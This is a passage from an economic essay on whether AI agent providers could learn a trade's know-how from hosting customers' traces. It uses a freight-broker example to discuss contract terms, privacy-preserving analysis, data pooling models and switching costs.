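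The most revealing item on OpenAI's list is the "structured output schema", which it counts as system data. Developers write these schemas to make the model answer in fixed fields. The broker's schema for comparing hauliers might have fields for price, refrigeration, past weekend delays and whether the owner answers his phone. A rival who saw those field names would learn what the broker thinks matters in a haulier. OpenAI doesn't say that it studies customers' schemas for this purpose, but its promise about improving its services covers customer content, and it puts schemas in a different category.

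Product telemetry is data that software sends back about its use, such as crashes, delays and whether a user accepted a suggestion. In 2025 Anthropic said the telemetry from Claude Code, its programming agent, covered reliability and usage patterns but not code or file paths, and users could turn it off. Acceptance data can help a provider improve its model. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported in 2025 that it had retrained its code-completion model on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. However, the training also used the surrounding code. A provider with only acceptance data might know that dispatchers reject one booking in nine, but it would have to guess their reasons.

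#### Anthropic's Clio

A provider can get much closer to the reasons by having a model read the conversations and report only what many of them have in common. Anthropic built a system for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in stages:

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations. A Claude model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user was trying to do. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
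2. A second model converts each short answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby answers.
3. Claude reads a sample of answers from each group, along with some similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and description for the group.
4. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, since a rare pattern might identify someone.
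5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information and arranges the groups under broader headings. Anthropic's analysts then browse the result, without seeing the conversations.

The researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 made-up conversations whose topics they knew in advance, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. They also ran it on a million real conversations from the consumer version of Claude.

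Suppose a provider ran something similar on the traces of all 101 brokers. The summary of the fish load might be "user overrides the cheapest quote for a chilled load before a weekend". If only one broker did this, the system would discard the group as too small, but if 60 did, the group would survive and an analyst would learn that experienced dispatchers distrust the cheapest quote on a Friday. The privacy steps protect each broker's identity well but do much less to protect what the brokers have in common, because the system is designed to find common patterns. What the analyst learns also depends on the set questions. "What was the user trying to do?" gives a list of tasks, but the analyst could also ask "Why did the user correct the agent?" and get something closer to a manual.

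Anthropic has applied a privacy-preserving analysis of this kind to business traffic. Its Economic Index report of September 2025 covered a million transcripts from its API, whose users are mostly businesses and developers. The report found that 77 per cent of the usage showed patterns of automation, where the customer hands over a whole task. It also sorted the work into categories from a US government list of occupational tasks. This is good evidence that a provider can study what its business customers do without training on their content. But these figures are much less detailed than a freight manual, and Anthropic published them, so its rivals and customers could read them too.

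#### Engineers and personal accounts

Some customers have the provider's staff work inside their business. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ forward-deployed engineers, who build a customer's agents on site, a practice Palantir made well known. Such an engineer can ask the dispatcher why she avoids the cheap haulier, hear about the two weekends, and ask about everyone else on her list. Her answers would include things that no trace contains. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI may use a customer's confidential information only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties, and may pass it only to people who need to know it. The agreement's confidentiality section has no "residuals" clause, which some technology contracts include to let staff use whatever they happen to remember.

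However, the engineer can't forget what he learned building this broker's agent, and he will build the next broker's agent faster. Consultants have always carried experience from client to client, and clients usually hire them for it. A provider can certainly gain the most valuable knowledge through its engineers, but that knowledge spreads slowly because only a few people carry it from job to job. There is little public evidence about how much of what these engineers learn ends up in products.

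Employees also bring their work to personal accounts. OpenAI's consumer terms that took effect on 1 January 2026 let it use people's content to develop and improve its services, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats. If the dispatcher pastes a haulier's email into her own ChatGPT account to draft a reply, the broker's contract doesn't protect the email. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer plans either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

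This happens on a large scale. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study of consumer accounts done with OpenAI's participation, found that a little under 30 per cent of messages in mid-2025 concerned work. Cyberhaven, which sells software for preventing data leaks, reported in 2024 that about 74 per cent of ChatGPT use at work went through accounts that the employer didn't control. Cyberhaven has a reason to want a large number, and the figure is from before many firms bought business accounts, but even a fraction of it would amount to a lot of emails. The information the provider gets is scattered, because a pasted email shows one decision by one person, usually without the outcome.

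A firm can create such a leak deliberately. If the broker builds an app that shippers use inside ChatGPT, its software sends quotes back into their conversations. Under its terms for app developers, OpenAI handles those quotes according to its agreement with the user, which may include using them to improve its services. If a shipper is on a consumer plan, OpenAI could therefore train on the broker's prices, even though the broker is a business customer.

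#### Paying people to recreate their work

A provider can also get know-how directly from the people who have it. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models like those junior bankers produce. Companies such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and consultants for similar work. For GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on things they had produced at work. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents from past and current jobs, after removing anything confidential.

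For general know-how, paying experts is better than reading traces. An expert can explain her reasons, produce examples of good and bad work, and grade the model's attempts. Her grades supply the outcomes that Kang and colleagues found so useful. At the bankers' rate, 50 retired dispatchers working 100 hours each would cost $750,000, which a large lab can easily afford. OpenAI's duty of confidentiality to the broker doesn't cover information that OpenAI develops independently or gets from a third party entitled to share it. But the dispatchers may owe duties to their old employers, and removing the confidential parts of a document is difficult because a method can be confidential even with all the names deleted.

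This channel has the strongest evidence of any here, since labs are already spending money on it in many professions. It also weakens the claim that providers get their knowledge from *hosting* firms' agents. Retired dispatchers could help train a model to treat cheap Friday quotes with caution, but they couldn't say which haulier left a load standing last week, or what each of 101 brokers paid for the same route this morning. If hosting gives a provider anything it couldn't buy, it is this kind of current information, in quantities no panel of experts could supply. This is also the information that providers have most clearly promised not to use.

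### What an outsider could verify

Karp bases his allegation of theft on what he says customers tell him in private, not on a documented breach. The broker would have difficulty documenting one.

A customer could begin by asking for an audit. OpenAI's (2025) data processing addendum allows one a year, at the customer's expense, to the extent that data protection law requires it. Where the law permits, OpenAI may offer a summary of its own audit reports instead. The addendum covers only personal data, which includes a dispatcher's name but not the rate for a chilled lorry to Aberdeen. The audit results are OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer that found something wrong couldn't simply publish it. OpenAI also holds independent security certifications, which show that it has controls on who can access data, but they don't show what data went into a particular model.

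The broker could also test whether the provider trains on its traces by inventing a haulier with a memorable name, putting him in the traces and later asking the provider's new models about him. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) used planted phrases of this kind to measure how much language models memorise. Answers that matched the planted details would be embarrassing for the provider, but their absence would prove very little. Models often fail to memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data, and a provider that trained on general lessons from the traces would have left the name out anyway.

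Technical guarantees could give customers stronger protection. With remote attestation, the processor in a provider's data centre signs a statement identifying exactly which program it is running, and the customer's software checks that statement before sending anything. If the program is open to inspection and cannot save or copy prompts, the customer needn't rely on the provider's good faith. Tetali, who leads the team building such tools at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. He also lists difficulties, including how to handle software updates and respond to incidents.

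Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards move in this direction by changing who holds the data and the keys, but they don't remove the need for trust. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design perfectly feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it. He points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. A customer would want to know what form that information takes and whether it ever leaves the customer's storage.

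Even a proven breach might not become public, because disputes with OpenAI go to binding arbitration, which is usually private. The 2025 agreement also caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberately training on customers' content would presumably count as wilful, but doing so accidentally through a misconfigured pipeline might not. In that case, a broker that pays £40,000 a year could recover no more than £40,000.

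Providers can reply that misusing customer data would cause them to lose more than damages. A lab caught training on one bank's data would probably lose that bank, then the other banks, and eventually much of its business revenue. The retention dispute is some evidence for this, because customers objected to a rule that only let Anthropic keep their data, for a stated safety purpose. A competitor used the rule against Anthropic about ten weeks after it took effect, and less than two weeks later Anthropic announced a way to avoid it. Firms that reacted this strongly to storage would be unlikely to ignore training. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that the announcement could set a pattern for future releases, in which a lab has to answer customers' concerns as well as offer a smarter model.

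But Anthropic had announced the retention rule openly. The threat of losing customers is a weaker check on practices customers can't see, because it then depends largely on the provider's own staff revealing them. Training on customers' content at scale would involve many engineers, any of whom could talk, so a large secret programme seems unlikely to stay secret for long, though a small one might.

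The customers who won the concession were also unusually powerful. Anthropic's discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These customers could refuse the new models, keep using the old ones or go to OpenAI. The freight broker has no such influence, and benefits from theirs only if providers extend the same terms to everyone. So far, providers have offered the stronger protections to "eligible" customers. If moving its agents to another provider became too expensive, the broker's threat to leave would matter less each year.

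The reply also applies only when a provider breaks a promise. OpenAI's customers have already accepted terms that let it classify their data to see how they use its services, so they would have little justification for leaving over that.

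## When knowledge pooled from many firms beats one firm's own

Suppose the provider learns from the traces of all 101 brokers, whether or not its contracts allow it. It could threaten the whole trade only if it knew more from combining their knowledge than any single broker knows. Whether it would depends on how alike the brokers are.

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways a product can improve by learning from customer data. In within-user learning, the product gets better for a customer through that customer's own repeated use, as when a Nest thermostat learns one household's habits. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from different customers, as when Google Maps uses the movements of all its drivers to predict traffic for each of them. An agent that remembers which haulier left a load of fish standing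 is more useful to the broker that taught it, but not to a broker in another region that has never dealt with that haulier. An agent that has learned to distrust the cheapest quote before a weekend might be useful to both brokers.

In their model, two firms compete on price over many periods. A product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without learning and f(N) is the value learning adds. With across-user learning, N counts all the customers the firm has served. With within-user learning, it counts the times the firm has served this particular customer. Serving customers now improves the product later, so a firm may sell below cost to attract them. A firm with less data can still win if it learns faster or can keep learning for longer, because each new customer is worth more to it.

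In the 2020 version of their paper, Hagiu and Wright prove that the condition for winning the market is the same whether a product learns from each user separately or across users, but that the winner earns more when it learns across users. A broker whose agent learns only from that broker's work can see that the longer it stays, the more it will lose by leaving, so it will want a lower price in return. A broker that contributes to a large pool has no such reason to ask for a lower price, because it can see that its own data hardly changes the pool. When a product learns in both ways, customers also have a reason to choose whichever platform they expect others to choose, because their own history will tie them to the platform they pick and they would rather be tied to the one with the largest pool.

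In speech recognition, learning pooled from many speakers has replaced learning from each customer. People once had to train programs such as Dragon to their own voices, and the software improved the more one person used it. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, describe how newer systems, pre-trained on existing databases, need little or no training to understand a new speaker. Voices are evidently similar enough that a system doesn't have to start again with each one, but brokers may differ more from one another.

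The pool also has to contain the right kind of record. Hagiu and Wright quote Dennis Mortensen, the founder of x.ai, whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. When he was asked in 2015 whether Google's vast stores of email and calendars were a threat, he replied that Google had "no data set, as in zero", because none of it showed a person negotiating with an agent. An agent platform has this kind of record for every line of business it serves.

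### Why one broker's refusal protects little

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, describe data as "nonrival", meaning that many firms can use the same data at once. A broker that shares a lesson about Friday quotes, for example, can still use that lesson itself. They argue that society may therefore gain when firms share data widely, but that firms may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them.

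Firms that hoard their knowledge have a point, because a lesson can stop being profitable even while it still works. If all 101 brokers learn to avoid the cheap haulier on Fridays, they will bid up the price of the reliable ones, and the broker that knew first will lose its margin. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't cover this loss. They explain in their slides that data in the model improves product quality, and that they deliberately leave out its use in decisions such as pricing.

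Even if a broker wants to keep its knowledge to itself, its rivals may already have given most of it away. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a platform and two users whose information is correlated. The platform values information about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at one half, so she sells her data. That data also reveals information about the second user, who now has less privacy left to protect and will accept a lower price for their own data.

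Suppose the two are brokers whose practices have a correlation of 0.9. If uncertainty is measured as variance, the first broker's data removes 81 per cent (0.9 squared) of the platform's uncertainty about the second. The second broker can protect only the remaining 19 per cent by refusing to sell, so it will accept about a fifth of what it would otherwise have asked. Its data would also reveal most of the first broker's practice, which lowers the first broker's price too. As the correlation approaches 1, the platform gets both brokers' data for almost nothing, however much they value their secrets. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse.

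*The economics of social data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) reaches a similar result for an intermediary that buys information from consumers and resells it to a producer. The intermediary only has to pay each consumer for the harm her own disclosure causes her, not for what other people's disclosures reveal about her. As the number of consumers grows, the intermediary captures the whole value of the information. An earlier version of the paper shows that when consumers are alike to begin with and the producer would use the data to set personal prices, the intermediary prefers to leave out their identities and sell only market-level information. A system like Clio could therefore hide every broker's identity and still weaken the brokers' bargaining position.

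Both models concern people selling personal data. A broker gets a better agent in return for its data, which some brokers will consider a good exchange. Bergemann and colleagues point out that consumers who already know their preferences precisely have little to learn from others, so sharing is more likely to leave them worse off. The same should be true of an expert broker. 101 brokers could also negotiate through a trade association, which would be much harder for millions of consumers.

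### A pricing rule for 101 brokers

What the provider can infer about a broker that refuses to join depends on how much brokers differ. Suppose the fish broker never joined the platform, but its 100 rivals did. The provider wants to know how many percentage points the fish broker should add to its price for a chilled load on a Friday.

Each broker's best figure depends on its hauliers and customers. It is the sector average plus a difference particular to that broker. Across brokers, these differences have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of d. If d is 16, a broker's best figure typically differs from the sector average by about 4 points.

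Each broker has to learn its best figure by trying prices. A single trial is typically off by about 10 points, a variance of 100, because so much else affects how a load turns out. Averaging the fish broker's 25 trials divides that variance by 25, so its own estimate has an error variance of 4 and is typically off by about 2 points.

The provider averages the estimates of the 100 brokers on its platform. Each one strays from the sector average for two reasons, the broker's real difference (variance d) and its luck in the trials (variance 4), so the average of all 100 has an error variance of (d + 4)/100. The provider then uses that average as its guess for the fish broker, whose own difference it can't see. Its total error variance is

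d + (d + 4)/100

which is 1.05 if d is 1, and 16.2 if d is 16. The table gives the error variance for three values of d and three sizes of pool. The last column is for a provider that has a very large pool and also hosts the fish broker.

| Variance between brokers (d) | The broker's own 25 trials | Pool of 10 others | Pool of 100 others | Pool of 1,000 others | Very large pool plus the broker's own trials |
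|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.005 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.08 | 4.008 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 18 | 16.2 | 16.02 | 3.2 |

The fish broker is off by about 2 points. A provider that has never seen the fish broker's records is off by about 1 point if brokers are much alike, and by about 4 if they differ a lot. With a very large pool, the second term disappears, and the provider beats the fish broker whenever d is below 4.

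Increasing the pool from 100 brokers to 1,000 changes little. The larger pool gives a better estimate of the sector average, which the provider already knew quite well, but it doesn't show how the fish broker differs from that average.

The insider's error variance of 4 assumes 25 trials; with n trials, it is 100/n. For a broker with only 4 trials, the error variance is 25, so the pool is more accurate even when brokers differ a lot. For a broker with 400 trials, it is 0.25, and the pool can be more accurate only if brokers are almost identical. Pooling is therefore most useful to newcomers and in situations that each broker rarely meets. If customs officers hold a lorry of live lobsters about once a year at each broker, no dispatcher gets much practice, but the platform has 100 cases a year to learn from. Hagiu and Wright call these edge cases and argue that where they matter, as with self-driving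 cars, extra data can stay valuable for much longer.

If the fish broker does join, the provider can combine its records with the pool, weighting each by its accuracy. With a very large pool, the error variance is 4d/(d + 4), which is always below the broker's own 4. But when d is 16, it is still 3.2, and most of that accuracy comes from the broker's own trials. A provider therefore has to host an unusual firm to learn much about it, because hosting its rivals adds little. Whether the combined estimate harms the broker depends on how the provider uses it. The broker would benefit if an agent used it to set the broker's own prices.

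The example understates what the provider can do, because a simple average ignores everything that might explain why brokers differ. A model could learn that brokers with many refrigerated hauliers should add less on Fridays, and those near ports more. Suppose 20 such characteristics explain seven eighths of the differences when d is 16, leaving an unexplained variance of 2. An ordinary regression on 100 brokers would then predict the outsider's figure with an error variance of about 3.6, slightly better than the broker's own 4. With 1,000 brokers it would fall to about 2.1, because 100 brokers are too few to estimate 20 effects precisely. The value of pooling therefore depends heavily on whether brokers differ for reasons that appear in records or for unrecorded reasons, such as a favour a haulier owes the dispatcher.

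In other respects the example overstates the provider's advantage. It assumes that the provider sees how each trial turned out, though in practice it often can't. It also assumes that the fish broker knows nothing about the sector beyond its own 25 trials, when its dispatcher may have worked for three other brokers and still know people at a fourth.

Errors can also have a common component, which Bergemann and colleagues allow for in their model. If all the brokers ran their trials during a winter of expensive diesel, the pooled data would give a very precise estimate of the right price for that winter, but the estimate might not hold for other winters. Fixing this would require data from more winters rather than more brokers.

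### Copying the best broker

A provider that averages across firms learns more about common practice than about any firm's distinctive edge. If one broker has found that lorries return half empty from a certain fish market on Fridays, and prices accordingly, its estimate counts for one hundredth of the average. Clio would probably discard the discovery as too rare. A provider that works only with averages could bring a newcomer up to the level of an ordinary broker fairly quickly. That would hurt ordinary brokers, but the best would keep most of their advantage.

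Copying the best broker's Friday figure instead would be a mistake for the provider, because each broker's figure suits its own hauliers and customers. Using one other broker's estimate gives an error variance of 2d + 4, which is 6 when d is 1 and 36 when d is 16. Both are higher than the error variance from using the pool's average.

But some methods are better for everyone, such as a quicker way of spotting a haulier who is about to cancel. Suppose brokers' methods differ in how much profit they earn per load, any broker could adopt any method, and the provider measures each broker's profit with an error variance of 4, as before. If true profits follow a bell curve with a variance of 16 (in pounds squared), the broker with the highest measured profit out of 100 will appear to earn about £11.20 a load more than average and will really earn about £9 more. If the variance of true profits is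 only 1, the top broker will appear to earn £5.60 more but will really earn only about £1.10 more, because most of its measured lead is luck.

A larger pool helps more in this kind of search. With a variance of 16, increasing the pool from 100 brokers to 1,000 raises the real advantage of the broker who appears best from about £9 to £11.60 a load, because a larger pool is more likely to include an exceptional broker. The Friday average gained almost nothing from the same increase.

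A provider that copies the best broker can at most match it. To do better than every broker, it would have to combine methods from several, perhaps handling customs the way one does and chilled loads the way another does. No broker could do this alone, because each sees only its own traces. This seems the most plausible way for pooled knowledge to beat the best firm in a trade, but the provider has to know which brokers are good at what, and the methods have to work outside the firms that developed them. The assistant in *Generative AI at Work* did something similar, but within a single company.

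Copying also means examining individual firms' records, so promises not to use customer content restrict copying more directly than averaging. A provider that keeps those promises and learns only from what many customers have in common will mostly learn what an ordinary broker does, much of which it could learn by hiring retired dispatchers.

### How much extra data has helped in practice

Amazon has one of the world's largest collections of sales records. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used proprietary data from its retail business to test whether having more data improved its forecasts. In theory, covering more products and following each product for longer should both help, with diminishing returns. Relative forecast errors should shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods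 a product has been on sale. Going from 100 products to 1,000 should therefore cut the first term by about two thirds.

In the data, forecasts improved as products built up longer histories, but adding products had essentially no effect. If brokers are like products, a provider would learn more about one broker by following that broker for longer than by adding others, as the pricing example predicts when d is large. The comparison is loose because forecasting Amazon's kettle sales is a narrower task than running a dispatch office, and a 2019 forecasting system was less able than a current language model to apply what it learned about one product to another.

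Search engines should be a better case for pooling. Two people who type the same words usually want similar things, and their clicks show which results they preferred. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data it used. According to the study's supplement, the search engine was Cliqz, majority-owned by the publisher Hubert Burda Media, and human assessors rated the results. More data about rare queries improved their results, and these queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic in the study. They also accounted for the differences in overall quality between search engines.

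This is good evidence that the data itself matters, because the algorithm stayed the same. It also fits the lobster case, where many users together supply what no single user has enough of. Klein and colleagues conclude that making large search engines share their data is necessary for more competition, but probably not enough.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured how quickly the benefit runs out. They took 43,991 search terms that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had no record of in the previous year, and followed each for a year as people began to search for it. They tracked the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicked on a result. People who search for a news story early may be more inclined to click than later searchers, so the researchers counted only changes in clicks that they could trace to Bing changing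 its top result.

Results improved by roughly the same amount each time the number of searches doubled. Going from 1 search to 5,000 raised the click-through rate by 6.1 percentage points, and on the fitted curve nearly half of that gain comes from the first 100 searches. Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data in addition to its own would raise Bing's overall click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. In their simulation, the extra data left Google's share of US desktop searches unchanged at 88.9 per cent, partly because people in their experiment responded little to the quality of results.

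They call this part of their work speculative. It relies on strong assumptions and extrapolates to popular queries from a curve fitted to new ones. The team also has ties to both companies. Microsoft supplied the search logs, three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation.

The two search studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When results improve logarithmically with data, a small search engine gains a lot from its first few hundred examples of a query, while one as large as Bing already has most of the benefit for most queries. In freight, an agent provider with 101 brokers is probably closer to Cliqz's position than to Bing's, particularly for rare problems. But its advantage from pooling would grow more slowly as it signed up more brokers.

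We can't infer much about a dispatcher's judgment from clicks or kettles. A language model already has a lot of general knowledge about freight from public text, so some of what it could learn from 100 brokers would be redundant. Models do lack specialist knowledge, as their poor results when writing their own skills suggest, but common practice is the part of a trade that public text is most likely to cover. A model can also use one broker's written explanation in a situation that the average of 100 prices would never cover.

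A more direct test of premise 3 would build a skill from the traces of 100 brokers, then give an agent real loads from broker 101. Researchers would compare the agent's results using that pooled skill, a skill built from broker 101's own traces, and both together. If the pooled skill did best on routine loads, brokers would have less private knowledge than they think. If it did best only on unusual jobs, such as customs disputes and live lobster shipments, the provider would have a useful product to sell to brokers, but not yet a reason to think it could replace them.

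## Whether the advantage lasts

Even a skill that beat every broker's own methods would be worth little to the provider if a rival could have an equally good one within months. Premise 4 therefore requires that rival providers, and the brokers themselves, cannot cheaply catch up before the provider has profited from the knowledge. Arguments for this premise often support a different claim instead, that customers cannot afford to leave.

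Knowing a lot about freight and having customers who find it hard to leave are separate advantages. A provider can keep its brokers because its software is awkward to replace, without learning anything about freight. It could also know more about freight than anyone while its brokers were free to leave in an afternoon and stayed only because its agents were the best. But each advantage strengthens the other, since a broker that stays keeps supplying its provider with new traces, and one that leaves supplies them to a competitor.

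### Cheap now, expensive later

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) say that a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. Some of these are learning costs, which a customer incurs once for each supplier, and others are transactional costs, which it incurs every time it switches. A dispatcher who has learned two agent systems can switch between them without relearning either, but somebody may have to reconnect the accounts each time.

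Their simplest model has two identical sellers and two periods. Serving the customer costs a seller c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing sellers costs the customer s. In the second period the current seller can charge just under c₂ + s, because its rival can't profitably charge less than c₂ and the customer would also have to pay s to change sellers. Both sellers foresee this, so they compete for the customer at the start until the price falls to c₁ − s. Suppose serving the fish broker costs £40,000 a year and changing sellers would cost the broker £15,000. The broker pays £25,000 in the first year and almost £55,000 in the second. The total is about £80,000, the same as if changing sellers were free.

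In this model the customer gets back at the start whatever it loses later, but that result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs more often raise prices and profits overall. Klemperer's shorter account, *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), gives one reason, which is that firms concentrate on exploiting their existing customers instead of competing hard for their rivals'. The low first price would also tempt the broker to hand over more of its work to agents than it would at the full price, and every skill and note it added would make leaving more expensive. The model leaves out this effect because it treats s as fixed.

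The theory also makes current prices hard to interpret. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 21 per cent in a month. Cheaper computing or ordinary competition could explain the fall, but so could providers cutting prices to sign up customers they will charge more later.

A provider could use what it knows about its customers to set a different price for each one. In one model that Farrell and Klemperer discuss, sellers can't tell which customers would find it expensive to move, so they charge all their old customers the same high price, and those who can move cheaply leave. If the sellers could set a separate price for each customer, nobody would leave. An agent platform can count a broker's skills, connections and active users, and could use these counts to estimate what the broker would lose by moving.

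### What the broker can take with it

The broker's skills are the easiest thing to move, because they are mostly plain text in an open format and often work with another company's model. But someone may have to rewrite scripts that rely on the old platform's features.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and its main competitors later adopted, does a similar job for connections. A small program called a server sits in front of the broker's booking software and offers any compatible agent a list of actions, such as searching for a booking or cancelling one, along with the information each action requires. The agent chooses an action and the server carries it out. Connecting five agent products to 20 business programs could take 100 connectors without a standard, but with one it takes 20 servers and five products that support the protocol.

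The broker can connect its new agent to the same servers, but the agent still has to log in to each program. An administrator also has to decide again what it may do alone, when it must ask for approval, and which employees may use it for what.

Setting up permissions can be the biggest part of deploying an agent in a large company. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) describes a global bank that built a capable compliance assistant in a weekend, then spent nine months and about $2 million trying to fit it to the bank's access rules and scattered data before giving up. Costa doesn't name the bank and works for HCLTech, which sells this kind of deployment work. The example also concerns a first installation. A bank that had completed one could probably reuse the cleaned-up data with another provider, though not all of the permission settings.

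Memory is usually text too, but some products, such as Claude Tag, leave it out of the customer's data exports. A customer that has trained a provider's closed model can't take the adapted weights elsewhere. This restriction may matter less than it once did. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed large companies and found that they had moved away from training their own versions of models and towards writing better prompts and sending different tasks to different models.

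A company can't export its staff's habits when it changes platforms. A dispatcher learns how much detail the agent needs, which mistakes to expect and when to stop checking its work, and some of that will be wrong for the next agent. This matters because people still seem to direct most business use of AI. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that firms' token use follows the same weekly pattern as their other card spending, steady through the working week and sharply lower at the weekend. This is only indirect evidence, because an agent answering customers' emails without supervision would also have less to do on a Sunday.

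The open standards therefore cover instructions and connections, but leave out most of the arrangements around them. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, compares this with databases. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, worked on any company's product. Oracle also offered its own extension, PL/SQL, and customers wrote decades of business logic in it. When they wanted to leave, they could move their standard SQL but had to rewrite the PL/SQL. Messer, an entrepreneur who has built network businesses, argues that companies should own the software around the model.

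The comparison probably overstates how much work rewriting takes. Much of an agent's setup is in ordinary English, and the new provider's agent can do a lot of the conversion itself. But it can't convert records that the old provider won't release, and somebody still has to check that the converted agent books lorries as well as the old one did. A broker with a good evaluation set could run the old cases through the new agent and look at the failures, but a broker without one would learn about the failures from its customers.

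### Paying two providers

Surveys and spending data show that many firms use several AI providers, and writers often take this as evidence that customers can leave.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran a survey on agent platforms in August 2026. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 169 respondents qualified, all from organisations with at least 100 employees. Of the 162 who named a primary platform, 53 named OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic. In total, 168 firms reported 216 uses of platforms from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, whether primary or not, so some firms used more than one.

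Many firms used a platform without making it their primary one. Of the 75 firms that used OpenAI's platform, 52 made it their primary one, compared with only 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The leader also changed between surveys, from Microsoft in the spring to Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. If firms were switching this freely, they would hardly be locked in, but Marshall warns that the sample changed each time, so the firms may not have switched. The respondents also chose to take part, and in August they leaned towards mid-sized companies outside technology.

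Costa writes that roughly 79 per cent of Anthropic's "enterprise customers" also pay OpenAI, and takes this as a sign that models are interchangeable. The figure comes from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which uses data from January 2026 and refers to "customers", not "enterprise customers". Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, sees only the card and bill payments of businesses that use its system. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company's large business customers don't pay by credit card. OpenAI had a reason to dispute a ranking it had just lost, but the objection is reasonable.

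The 79 per cent is also out of date. In October, according to Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, 44.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 per cent paid for any AI at all. The first two figures add up to 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6 per cent of businesses must have paid both, up from 16 per cent. That is at least 64 per cent of Anthropic's customers, possibly a smaller share than in January.

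A chart in Messer's Fortune article shows the share of enterprises "running" three or more families of AI models rising from 68 to 81 per cent. The numbers match those of Wang and colleagues, who work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. They surveyed 100 executives at companies among the world's 2,000 largest, without random sampling, and their 81 per cent covers models "in testing or production". Counting tests raised the share of companies using Anthropic's models from 44 per cent to over 63 per cent. A company could also get all its models through a single platform, such as Microsoft's Foundry, and it would then still depend on Microsoft even if it switched models every week.

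None of this measures how hard it is to move an established workflow to another platform. A broker might use one provider for quotes and another for customs forms, and find both hard to replace. Ramp explains the overlap in much the same way, with engineers preferring one model and the sales team another. To show that switching is easy, a study would have to follow one job, such as booking chilled loads, from one platform to another and record how long the move took, what it cost and what mistakes occurred.

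Some customers do leave, which is the best evidence that they can. In January, about 4 per cent of each company's customers on Ramp cancelled, which would come to 39 per cent over a year if every customer were equally likely to cancel each month and the rate held. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, and calls switching costs minimal. Wang and colleagues think these costs are rising, and point to companies that stay with OpenAI's older models because they work well enough. Both may be right about different customers. A firm whose agents have handled its bookings for two years has much more to move than a firm with a few chat subscriptions, which can cancel them easily.

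Having a second provider still helps, because the broker has already signed a contract with it and the broker's staff have learned its product. Farrell and Klemperer point out that when the main obstacle to switching is learning to use a new product, a buyer may try another seller just to strengthen its bargaining position. A second provider also matters for premise 4, because a broker that gives similar work to two providers lets both see how it is done.

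### How rivals catch up

Some knowledge stops being worth having before anyone can copy it. Imagine that a provider gains the same number of useful lessons every month, and that a fixed share δ of everything it knows goes out of date each month. Its stock of current knowledge levels off once the losses match the gains. A rival that starts with nothing, but hosts just as many brokers, will after t months have this share of the incumbent's stock:

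1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ

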